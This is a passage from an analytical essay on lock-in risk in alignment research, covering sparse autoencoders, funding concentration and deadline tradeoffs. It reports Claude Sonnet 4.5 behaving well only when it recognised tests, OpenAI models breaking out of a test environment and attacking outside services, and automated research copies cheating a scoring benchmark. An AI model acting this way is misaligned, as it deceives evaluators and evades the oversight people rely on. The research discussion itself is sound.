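The other favourite of 2023 was interpretability, which would have received the most funding under Samuel Hammond's proposal for a Manhattan Project. As evidence of progress, Hammond cited OpenAI's attempt to use GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2. A neuron in a language model is a unit that produces a number for each piece of text the model reads. OpenAI showed GPT-4 passages in which a neuron had been especially active and asked for a short description of what activated it. GPT-4 then used only the description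 to predict the neuron's activity on other passages, and OpenAI scored the description by how closely the prediction matched the actual activity.

Only about 1,000 neurons got a good description, and Hammond writes in an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation that, by OpenAI's own account, most of those were "not very interesting". The more interesting ones tended to respond to several unrelated things. Hammond also points out that the method uses a stronger model to explain a weaker one. A developer therefore has no stronger model with which to check its newest one.

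Neurons respond to several features because a network can store more features than it has neurons. Two neurons, for instance, can represent three features as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, measuring along its direction gives 1 and measuring along each of the others gives −½, so the features are still easy to tell apart. But the first neuron responds to all three features, so no short description of it will be right. Interpretability researchers concluded that they should look for directions instead of neurons.

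### Sparse autoencoders

From late 2023 many of them used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to find those directions. It is a small network that takes the list of numbers x describing a model's activity at some point, turns it into a much longer list f that is nearly all zeros, and then uses f to rebuild a copy of x. In one common version, training makes the following sum as small as possible:

(difference between x and its copy)² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in f)

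The first part keeps the copy accurate, the second keeps the list sparse, and λ sets the balance between them. If all goes well, each entry in f corresponds to one idea a person can recognise, such as a question mark or a reference to violence.

The approach grew quickly. In an early progress report, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale up sparse autoencoders and to study their basic science. In September 2025 the podcaster Robert Wiblin wrote that interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

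In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful in practice by trying to detect harmful requests to a language model, including requests disguised with tricks that the detector had not seen in training. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 examples of unfamiliar kinds. They compared the sparse autoencoder with a linear probe, a long-standard method that takes a weighted sum of the model's raw activity. They expected the sparse autoencoder to do better on unfamiliar tricks, because a detector based on a few meaningful features should be harder to fool.

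The autoencoder did worse than the linear probe. Given one harmful and one harmless request of an unfamiliar kind, the probe ranked them correctly about 99.9% of the time. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A detector that used about 20 features could fit them, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. Retraining the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder was also losing information, because a linear probe given only its copy of the activity scored up to five percentage points lower on the unfamiliar examples.

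The autoencoder's one success was to reveal that all the questions in the training data were harmless, so a detector could have learned to look for question marks. The team corrected this flaw before the main comparison, and the correction helped the linear probe too. They decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority and suggested that the field was "over-invested" in them, but still thought some people should work on them.

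Other tests pointed the same way, which makes it less likely that the single task was an unlucky choice. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders even where they had first looked promising. Two members of the DeepMind team also worked on that paper, so the two results are not fully independent. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how early results misled the researchers more than once, and how the gains disappeared when they looked for a strong rival method. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), by a separate group, reports an artificial test in which the true features were known beforehand and sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

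DeepMind's interpretability team announced a wider change at the start of December 2025, which Nanda (2025) explained in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now starts from a safety problem, tries the simplest method first, and judges success by results on a task. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped misbehaving in the company's existing alignment tests only because it could tell that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to this awareness, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Comparing a single pair of prompts was the best way to find the direction, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them.

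### Where the work is now

Arb Research estimated how many people worked full time on some of these approaches in 2025, and listed papers and posts for each. Its reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and the categories overlap, so the figures are rough.

| Approach | When it was a favourite | People in 2025 | Work listed for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of ideal agents | 2016 | No estimate | 10 |
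| Learning values by assisting people | 2016 | No estimate | 5 |
| Debate | 2019 | No estimate | 6 |
| RLHF and related training methods | From 2019 | More than 500 | 16 |
| Weak models supervising strong ones | 2023 | 2–20 | 4 |
| Reverse-engineering networks | 2023 | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 2024 | 50–100 | 44 |
| AI control | Newer | 5–50 | 22 |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | Newer | 10–100 | 17 |

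The once-popular approaches to alignment all survive, but most are small. The theory of ideal agents has lost the most standing. Arb Research estimates that only one to ten people work on the problem of agents that rewrite themselves. Value learning partly survives as RLHF. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, by a researcher at a Berkeley alignment centre, groups RLHF with learning from behaviour.

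Sparse autoencoders have the longest list in the table, in the same year that DeepMind's team moved away from them. Much of that work was probably under way before the bad results came out, so the list shows how much a field can have in progress when its favourite method gives poor results. It doesn't show that people ignored those results.

### Would the programme have backed the wrong thing?

On a pessimistic reading, this history supports the worry about lock-in. Specialists would have recommended a different approach to a government at each date, and only RLHF later came to dominate. A programme begun in 2016 would have hired mathematicians to study ideal agents, shortly before language models became the systems that mattered. One begun in 2023 on Hammond's plan would have trained a large workforce for interpretability just as the field adopted a tool that its leading users would give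 lower priority within two years.

The same events may also show a field correcting itself. DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and wanted them to work, but it tested them against a simpler method and published the disappointing results. The United States, by contrast, was still running a diffusion plant nearly 70 years after dropping the centrifuge. Switching approaches was also easy for DeepMind's team, which argues that its skills carried over well to the new work. The mathematics of value learning also carried over to RLHF. If that is typical, a programme that began with the wrong approach would still have trained people who could move to a better one.

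I find neither reading fully convincing on its own, but the sparse autoencoder case favours the pessimists in one respect.

For most of 2024 the DeepMind team measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could copy a model's activity with a given number of features. New designs kept improving that score, but the team later admitted it did not know what the improvement meant. A crash programme needs milestones, and this score would have been easy to write into a contract. The programme's directors could have reported success every year while autoencoders remained no better than linear probes at the tasks people wanted them for.

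The DeepMind team was also free to abandon sparse autoencoders, because its salaries did not depend on them and it did not need permission from the people who had promoted them. In the comments under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a critic who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of safety problems complains that the approach was "so dominant for years" and that the outcome was foreseeable. If one office had paid for most of the field, such critics would have had more trouble finding work, and the team would have had more to lose by agreeing with them.

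However, an approach can lose popularity without having failed. Sparse autoencoders became less popular after direct tests, but Superalignment ended in a company quarrel, and nobody has refuted debate or the theory of ideal agents. Researchers designed both for systems much more capable than the ones they could experiment on. Either might look better now if it had received as much effort as RLHF, just as steam cars might if they had been developed for decades. The history can therefore show that an early programme would have backed approaches that later became unpopular, but not that those approaches were wrong.

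Comparing three possible starting dates can't show how a programme would have behaved. With more money in 2016, somebody might have tried human feedback on language models sooner, or found the limits of sparse autoencoders in months by paying a second team to test them. Three dates in one small field are also too few to estimate how often a programme would back the wrong approach, and anyone choosing them today knows what happened next.

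DeepMind's new way of working also carries a risk. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers must beat simpler methods on practical tasks, work will survive because it passes that test rather than because it helps people understand the model. Another commenter on DeepMind's announcement similarly objects that scientists seldom know in advance what a major discovery will be good for. A programme that adopted DeepMind's rule today would avoid the mistake of 2024, but it might end slow work that has not yet produced results.

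RLHF is the approach most likely to be locked in already. It had an early lead, it improves products, and more people work on it than on any other approach in the table. OpenAI said in 2023 that RLHF would not work on systems much more intelligent than their supervisors, but companies had good reason to keep using it and its successors because these methods work on the models they sell now. Nobody can yet test RLHF on systems that intelligent, where it is expected to fail, whereas researchers were able to run a test in 2025 that sparse autoencoders failed.

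## Is alignment research already narrow without a government programme?

RLHF became the leading approach without a government programme, so a crash programme would enter a field where other funders already favour some approaches. The fair test is whether the programme would make that field narrower or broader.

### Who employs and pays the researchers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 600 people working full time on technical AI safety in 2025, twice as many as in 2022, across 67 organisations. The six largest employers, led by the UK AI Security Institute with 50 people and Anthropic with 40, had about a third of them. No employer dominates on these figures, but staff are unevenly spread across specialities. Organisations labelled as interpretability groups had 122 staff, while those working on the theory of ideal agents had eight. The labels are crude, since all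 40 people at Anthropic are counted as interpretability researchers.

The count also seems to miss many people inside the companies. It includes only 15 safety researchers at OpenAI, while the columnist Parmy Olson puts the number at about 200. According to *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Olson's column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), she found about 373 people working on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of the four companies' staff. Arb Research's estimate that more than 500 people work on RLHF and related training methods is hard to reconcile with either count. Much of the disagreement is probably about whether someone who makes a commercial model follow instructions is a safety researcher. If such people count, companies employ a much larger share of the field, and more of the field works on RLHF and its successors.

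Funding is more concentrated than employment. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives estimates for the main private funders, updated on 1 November.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
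| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about 72% of the 2025 total and will probably give about 54% of the 2026 total, although some money appears in the table twice. Most of its funds come from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz is also paying for nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main grant round this year, so the smaller funders are less independent than they look. The OpenAI Foundation, which will probably be the second-largest funder, owns a large stake in OpenAI.

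### What the companies leave out

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted by topic 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Improving human feedback accounted for 39% of them and interpretability for 24%. Only two were about safety by design, which means building systems that are safe from the start, for instance with formal proofs of how they will behave. One was about creating misaligned models to study them. None was about AI control or dangers that arise when several AI systems interact.

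Delaney and colleagues looked for commercial reasons behind this pattern. Safety research can protect a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. RLHF, for example, makes a chatbot more useful and less likely to offend customers. The team expected safety by design, research on interacting systems and research on deliberately misaligned models to progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists or academics supported them.

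Some of the gaps have narrowed since. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) credits Redwood Research, a non-profit, with pioneering work on AI control, an active line of research by 2025. Google DeepMind has joined ARIA and several charities in offering up to $10 million for research on interacting AI systems. So a subject that companies neglect can still grow if someone else pays for it.

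Companies also have an outsized influence on what other researchers read. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities, using 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The universities published about twice as many of these papers, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were each cited far more than any of the universities. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers on generative AI dealt with risks in use, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical advice.

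The universities' figure was hardly better, at 6%, so commercial motives can't be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues point out that outsiders seldom get the records that would show how people use a model and what goes wrong. More grants would not solve that problem unless the government also got access to the data.

Much of the research on present harms belongs to a separate community, usually called AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate it is from AI safety. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. They classified the authors by the keywords in their papers and linked people who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. About 83% of collaborations were within one community,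 significantly more than when they shuffled the labels at random. 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two communities.

The two fields are less separate than those numbers suggest, because 51% of the authors in the network had used keywords from both. But safety researchers mostly ask how to control a very capable system, while ethics researchers ask whose interests it serves. Officials who took all their advice from one camp might not notice that they had adopted its definition of the problem. The separation also has an advantage, since Zollman's model suggests that a group is slower to abandon an idea another group has dismissed if the two have little contact.

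### Looking under the streetlight

Researchers who are free to choose their own problems may still crowd into the same ones. The essay *The Field of AI Alignment* compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. It argues that they work on problems where they can make progress and neglect the ones likely to decide whether humanity survives.

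This can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest. In the essay's example, Alice spends a few months on how to get a model to reveal what it knows, correctly realises she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets some small results. He keeps going, and funders keep paying him because they can see he is making progress on something but can't easily tell whether it matters.

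An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 researchers are split equally between a hard problem and an easier one. Each year, half of those on the hard problem give up, as do a tenth of those on the easier one. After three years, about six people are left on the hard problem and 36 on the easier one, so the hard problem's share falls from 50% to 15%. A programme that hired ten times as many people on the same terms would have the same share. If longer grants cut the yearly losses on the hard problem from a half to a quarter, its share after three years would be 37%.

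The author similarly argues that a company chief executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly, and who hears two experts' theories of its dangers, will tend to adopt the one that is easier to reconcile with going fast.

The essay makes a weaker case that the popular problems are the wrong ones. It mostly assumes this, and concedes that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. Surveys of the field can't settle the question, because they also depend on what is easy to see. Arb Research admits that its review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems".

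In June 2026, two people who work on AI safety argued in a post called *PSA* that almost nobody was working directly on how to align a superintelligence. They could name only a few groups that were. One commenter replied that a few hundred people were doing direct alignment work. The commenter thought that methods for supervising, interpreting and testing today's models would probably stay useful as models improve, and that the critics had never given a persuasive reason to dismiss them.

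The best argument for working on current models is that researchers can test their ideas and get feedback. DeepMind's team was able to test sparse autoencoders and learned that they were disappointing. Somebody developing a theory of ideal agents may work for years without a result that forces them to change their mind. Another commenter argued that since the 18th century new sciences have usually grown out of trial and error, with the theory coming later. Others offered general relativity as a counterexample, since Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916 and physicists didn't detect them until 2015.

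The dispute depends on how different a superintelligence would be from today's models. If the difference is small, people can improve their methods a little with each new model, but if it is large, they may not survive to learn from the first serious failure. A commenter suggested that people who try to align current models will come to favour methods that work only because the models are weak. If those methods then stop working, a field that rewards only quick experimental results will have few other ideas to try.

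### Did alignment research speed up AI?

A former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher makes a more serious accusation in the 2026 essay *What just happened?*, which charges "pragmatic" safety researchers with "pessimization", the tendency to bring about the opposite of one's stated goals. These researchers joined or defended AI companies because they expected to make AI safer, and they seldom objected when others used the same reasoning to justify building stronger models.

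The essay gives examples from three companies. At OpenAI, people concerned about safety applied RLHF to language models to create InstructGPT. Human judges preferred its answers to those of a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. Other alignment researchers worked on WebGPT, which could search the internet, partly because they thought searching would make the model more honest. ChatGPT drew on both projects, and its launch brought billions of dollars into AI. At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, helped start the company's first large language model and then led work on a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic described building the predecessor of its Claude models as a way to tackle alignment directly.

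Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, has defended this work. He argues that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations, and that holding progress back now would make it more abrupt later. The essay questions the first claim because of the InstructGPT result, and argues that people can use the second to excuse speeding up almost anything.

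Some of the essay's evidence is personal recollection, and nobody knows how soon the companies would have developed RLHF without alignment researchers. The author does not claim to know whether faster progress has been bad for the world. But the history supports the narrower point that the alignment research companies used most was the kind that improved their products. A government that defined alignment loosely could subsidise product development in the part of the field that least needs public money.

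### What public money has added

A government can fund research that has no commercial value, as Britain's Alignment Project did. The project drew applicants from 466 institutions, and the UK AI Security Institute says the 60 winning projects cover fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Its advisers include a psychologist and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a short post by an outside observer, calls the research agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad".

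Some of the British money went to safety by design, a gap that Delaney and colleagues had identified. LawZero's attempt to build an AI with as little agency as possible and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme both take this approach. OpenAI, a leading company, also saw a need for work of this kind. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company contributed to the Alignment Project because it wanted to support ideas that researchers can pursue outside the leading laboratories.

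It is too early to tell whether the projects will produce anything useful, and funding a range of approaches is easier than getting good results from a range of them. The fund was also not fully independent of the industry, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services all contributed.

The American government, by contrast, chose two areas for its AI Forge programme, interpretability and robustness, that already made up 37% of the company papers Delaney and colleagues counted. The programme's third area, AI control, was missing from those papers. University researchers may approach these subjects differently from companies, but public money broadens a field only if officials choose to use it for that purpose.

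### Resolution

The largest recent attempt to broaden alignment research was privately funded. In June 2026, members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project, joined with Timaeus, a non-profit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. They formed a new non-profit led by Irving, called Sequent and later renamed Resolution. In its launch announcement, Resolution said that safety research at AI companies had "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental.

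Resolution's founders want reasons to expect that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well in situations nobody can test. One such reason would be a proof that a training method makes unsafe behaviour sufficiently rare, given enough data and training time. Mathematicians have such proofs for some simpler learning algorithms, but not for neural networks. Resolution plans to prove results under simplifying assumptions, then change how developers train real models so that those assumptions are closer to true.

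The founders expect different theories to make up for one another's gaps. For example, debate might be safe if both debaters played perfectly, but that doesn't help if training never produces such debaters. A theory of how networks learn could show what kinds of debaters will result from training.

They also plan to have AI systems do much of the mathematics and run many of the experiments. They could then catch a false result either by trying to prove it or by testing it. They are not confident this will work in time, because AI systems make mistakes that are hard to spot and are still worse than the best researchers at judging which questions to ask.

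In July Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant, $160 million to Resolution. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* splits this into an initial $108 million and $52 million that depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. The full grant is more than four times what the Alignment Project divided among 60 projects.

Resolution adds something that companies lack, but it also brings several approaches into one organisation. Research directors will choose their own topics and staff, and all will report to Irving. The founders acknowledge that the pull towards uniformity they saw in companies could affect their own organisation. They may also hire experienced people whom other groups need, and they don't plan to train beginners.

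### One foundation or one government

Coefficient Giving already has two features of a crash programme, size and urgency. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. It confirmed a grant to Resolution six weeks after their first conversation. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving does not direct its grantees' research, but it decides which of them can afford to grow.

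Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, thinks Coefficient Giving has too much power for one organisation. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026) offers a useful test of whether a field depends too much on a funder: whether anyone else could take over as a group's main supporter if that funder left. For many of Coefficient Giving's grantees, the answer is no. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. He has an interest in the matter, since he runs his own fund and more funders would mean more work for advisers.

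Lewars acknowledges that having more funders also has a drawback. If each can fund projects alone, a harmful project needs support from only the most enthusiastic one. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project and a 70% chance of rejecting a good but unusual one.

| Independent funders | Chance that a harmful project gets money | Chance that a good, unusual project gets none |
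|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 70% |
| 5 | 41% | 17% |

Five funders are clearly better if the worst outcome of the research is wasted money, but the extra risk could outweigh the gain if the research might speed up dangerous AI, as RLHF may have done. The calculation also assumes that the funders decide independently, which is doubtful when they share donors and advisers.

Coefficient Giving, the field's biggest funder, has used its size to back neglected work. Besides funding Resolution, it gave $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Its largest grant went to theorists, which is not what one would expect if the streetlight argument were right, but those theorists now depend on its continued interest.

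A government could do both more damage and more good than a foundation. It can compel companies to share data or join a project, as Hammond proposed, and its choice of tests can become a standard for a whole industry. Coefficient Giving can do neither. But legislators and auditors can force officials to explain a public programme, as Congress's auditors did with the centrifuge plant, while a private foundation has to satisfy only its donors and the law.

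If a government added $1 billion a year to the private funding expected for 2026, Coefficient Giving's share of the total would fall from 54% to 35%, and a researcher it had turned down could apply to another large funder. The new funder would help only if it judged proposals differently. The pool of experienced people is small, and Irving has already moved from running a government's alignment research to leading the organisation that received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. A government advised mainly by people Coefficient Giving already supports would probably make similar choices.

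## Does a short deadline change the answer?

Alignment researchers may have much less time than the engineers who built reactors and centrifuges. In a simple forecast cited by the Institute for Progress, the evaluation group METR expects AI to automate over 99% of AI research and development by 2032. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028. If systems too powerful to control follow soon after, a programme that starts now has perhaps two to six years to produce useful results. With so little time, lock-in can seem like a secondary concern.

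### What a test is worth when time is short

Testing an unfamiliar approach takes time now and brings benefits only later, so it is worth less as the deadline gets closer. Suppose a programme's leading approach produces ten units of useful work a year. Testing a rival would occupy the whole staff for a year, so the programme would lose ten units. There is a 20% chance that the rival turns out to produce 15 units a year. Otherwise the staff go back to the leading approach. On average, the test would add one unit (20% of five) in each later year, so it is worth running only if more than 11 years remain, counting the year of the test.

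A test that lasts c years loses 10c units and gains T − c, where T is the time left in years, so it is worth running if T is greater than 11c. With four years left, a three-month test is worth running but a year-long one is not. The 11 depends on the invented numbers, but in any example of this kind the result depends on how long the test takes compared with the time left.

This is the best case for backing the current favourite, but it depends on the favourite doing some good every year. Alignment might instead be all or nothing, so that a method counts only if it works when someone needs it. Suppose two years remain, any method takes a year to make ready, and the favourite has a 10% chance of working however long people refine it. The staff could spend the first year testing a rival. If the rival has a 20% chance of passing, and a 50% chance of working if it passes, the overall chance of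 success rises from 10% to 18% (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10%). If the favourite had a 60% chance, the test would be pointless, because even a rival that passed would be less likely to work.

A short deadline favours the leading approach only if that approach is fairly likely to work. RLHF is the current leader, and OpenAI has doubts about whether it will work on a superintelligence. Anyone who shares those doubts has a reason to keep looking for other approaches, even with two years left.

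Nobody knows the deadline, either. Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world, and that planners should take this uncertainty seriously. In the first example, suppose the deadline is equally likely to be two years away or 30. The year-long test loses nine units if the deadline is two years away and gains 19 if it is 30, for an average gain of five. The test is therefore worth running on average, although it has an even chance of being a waste. Someone who plans only for the shorter deadline will explore too little.

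### Early work and late work

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) is about when people should work on dangers that could destroy humanity or its prospects. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, describes several effects, some of which favour working earlier and others later.

Nearsightedness is one reason to wait. People working long before a danger arrives can't see it clearly, and may spend years on the wrong problem. The researchers who worked on ideal agents in 2016 could not have known that language models would soon matter most. Today's researchers can study language models directly, though superintelligent systems may differ from language models as much as those models differ from ideal agents.

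Course setting favours starting early, because a small field is easier to redirect than a large one. The same fact worried Paul David in his discussion of "blind giants", but here it is a reason to act early. Growth and self-improvement also favour an early start, since people recruited or trained early can use their skills for longer. Ord recommended more work of these kinds "over the next decade", a decade that ended in 2024.

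The last effect, serial depth, is the hardest for a crash programme to overcome. Some research has to happen in order. For example, nobody can prove a theorem before someone has found the right definition, and hiring ten times as many people doesn't make such a sequence ten times faster. The essay *Manhattan project for aligned AI* gives this as a reason to doubt that even 40 well-funded top scientists could solve alignment within a few years, starting from the state of the field when it was written. A commenter on the essay adds that the bomb's builders mainly needed two numbers, the critical mass of uranium-235 and the rate at which they could separate it. They could estimate how long the job would take by dividing the first by the second, but no one can do a similar calculation for alignment.

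The essay concludes that researchers should use the time before a crash programme to narrow the field to an approach that a large team could then refine quickly. This need not cause lock-in, because researchers in a small field can still change their minds about which approach to pursue. A government that waits for them to choose would at least be following the research. The danger is that the deadline arrives first, and the programme has to choose an approach itself in its opening weeks.

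### A choice nobody could take back

The historical cases of lock-in could be reversed, even if doing so was slow or expensive. Britain eventually replaced its small coal wagons, and the United States closed its last diffusion plant.

A faulty alignment method might become impossible to replace if a company built it into an AI system powerful enough to stop people from retraining or replacing that system. In Arthur's model, a large subsidy can rescue a losing technology even at a late stage, but in this case no amount of spending would make it possible to switch to a better method.

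A short deadline also makes a temporary mistake more serious. The American search for a human cancer virus lasted 14 years before the government ended it, and cancer research recovered. A mistake of the same length that began today would last until 2040. If someone released a superintelligent system in 2030, AI safety research would have no chance to recover, however good it was at correcting itself.

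The argument depends on a system becoming impossible to correct, which has not happened, though there are some warning signs. The Institute for Progress describes an incident in July 2026 in which several unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a test environment, take over one of the company's computing clusters and attack outside services. The institute cites this as evidence that companies sometimes struggle to control new models, which is much less serious than losing control of one permanently. Companies can still retrain today's models, and they replace them often.

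Irreversibility does not by itself favour either a crash programme or caution about one. Without a programme, a company would still have to use some method in its most powerful system, probably a descendant of RLHF. Irreversibility does make methods designed to keep a system correctable more valuable, since these would let people change their minds about everything else. It also makes waiting more valuable. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) argues that if people stopped developing AI, they would be unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting. If Grace is right, people could undo the mistake of stopping too early, but perhaps not that of releasing a system too early.

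### When AI does the research

The calculation for the year-long test assumed a fixed speed of research. If AI can run the same test in a week, a programme with two years left has time for a lot of exploration.

Automation is advancing quickly. The Institute for Progress reports that the length of software tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they take people, has been doubling roughly every seven months. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It made the estimate in September using ratings from its own models.

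The institute also cites an experiment in alignment research itself, in which it says Anthropic's models achieved a "97% performance improvement" and two human researchers 23%. Those figures are actually shares of a gap. As Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains, a weak model trained a stronger one, as in the Superalignment team's experiment. The score was

(strong model's result − weak teacher's result) / (best possible result − weak teacher's result)

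where the best possible result is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best possible result is 80%, a score of 0.23 means that the strong model is right 64.6% of the time, and a score of 0.97 means 79.4%.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. The comparison favoured the copies, which had the researchers' code to start from. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in their technical report on the experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that the copies could also submit as many answers for scoring as they liked.

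The experiment's cost matters more for lock-in than its score. It cost about $18,000, and each of the nine copies of Claude started from a different research direction, so trying a direction cost about $2,000. The biomedical scientists Kyle Myers studied needed a fourfold increase in funding to change direction slightly, but a copy of Claude needed only a sentence or two of instructions. It had no career to protect and no students trained in the old method. Several directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail did well, which suggests that cheap trials could revive ideas that experts have dismissed.

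The experiment also showed how automation could narrow a field. When the researchers did not assign different directions, the copies soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the people had. Wen and colleagues sorted the ideas into 11 families and measured their variety by Shannon entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the share of copies working in each family. Nine copies working in nine different families give an entropy of about 3.2 bits, and nine working in the same family give zero. Without assigned directions the entropy collapsed quickly, and with them it did not.

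The copies shared a forum where each could read the others' findings, much like the well-connected groups in Kevin Zollman's model. All nine were also the same AI model, which made them more alike than any group of human scientists. If that AI model has a mistaken idea of what alignment is, a thousand copies will share it. A director could easily assign each copy a different starting point, but somebody would have to think of those starting points, and would probably think first of existing approaches.

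Even when trials are cheap, researchers also need a way to tell which ones succeeded. Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single objective score, and says most alignment problems are not nearly as neat. The copies still tried to cheat. On a set of mathematics problems, one found that the most common answer was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it without using the teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from having ideas to designing tests of them. If so, a bad test would do more damage than it did in DARPA's contests, because thousands of copies would be working without rest to score well on it.

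Approaches that end in a proof may also benefit from automation. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, writes in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that AI has gone from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. A computer can check a proof much more reliably than a person can judge an essay, so automation could revive theoretical work that once took a mathematician years. However, the computer can't check whether the proof's assumptions are true of a real neural network.

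Trying an approach is also easier than adopting it. The best method from the experiment scored 0.94 on new mathematics problems but only 0.47 on coding problems, and when Anthropic used one of the top methods to train a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, it made no significant difference. An alignment team at the organisation Arcadia Impact built a system to speed up its own research. According to *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026), the system did not speed up the research, but it was useful for studying how such systems fail.

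Automation may bring the deadline closer too. If AI makes every kind of research ten times faster, a test takes a tenth of the time, but so does the rest of the work needed to reach superintelligence, so the test is no more worthwhile than before. Alignment research could even speed up less than capabilities research because, according to Anthropic, it often involves vaguer problems. It isn't clear that this acceleration has begun. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic's measurements showed faster growth in capabilities with its recent Mythos models, while independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no speed-up as of August 2026.

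Relying on automated researchers could also tie the field more closely to RLHF, because the models proposing and assessing alternatives would have been trained with RLHF or its successors. If that training has left a fault that people can't see, the search for a replacement would depend on models that have the fault.

### Seek a pause, or spend a lead?

In the autumn of 2026, people who fear superintelligence argued publicly about how to use the time left. Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026) sorted their plans into two groups. Under Plan A, governments agree on a global pause, which Alexander hopes would last decades. Plan C applies if governments fail to agree. The companies that take alignment seriously would stop just short of superintelligence, use their joint lead over the next company, perhaps two months or six, for alignment research, and release a system they hope is aligned just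 before that company catches up.

Alexander prefers Plan A but wants people to prepare for Plan C in case Plan A fails. He argues against a position he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), the view that worried companies, employees and countries should stop regardless of what anyone else does.

The two plans would give researchers very different amounts of time. Under the 11-to-1 rule from the first example, they would have time for tests of these lengths:

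| Situation | Time left | Longest test worth running |
|---|---|---|
| Plan C with a two-month lead | 2 months | 5 days |
| Plan C with a six-month lead | 6 months | 2 weeks |
| No pause, superintelligence in 2030 | About 4 years | 4 months |
| Pause until 2040 | About 14 years | 15 months |

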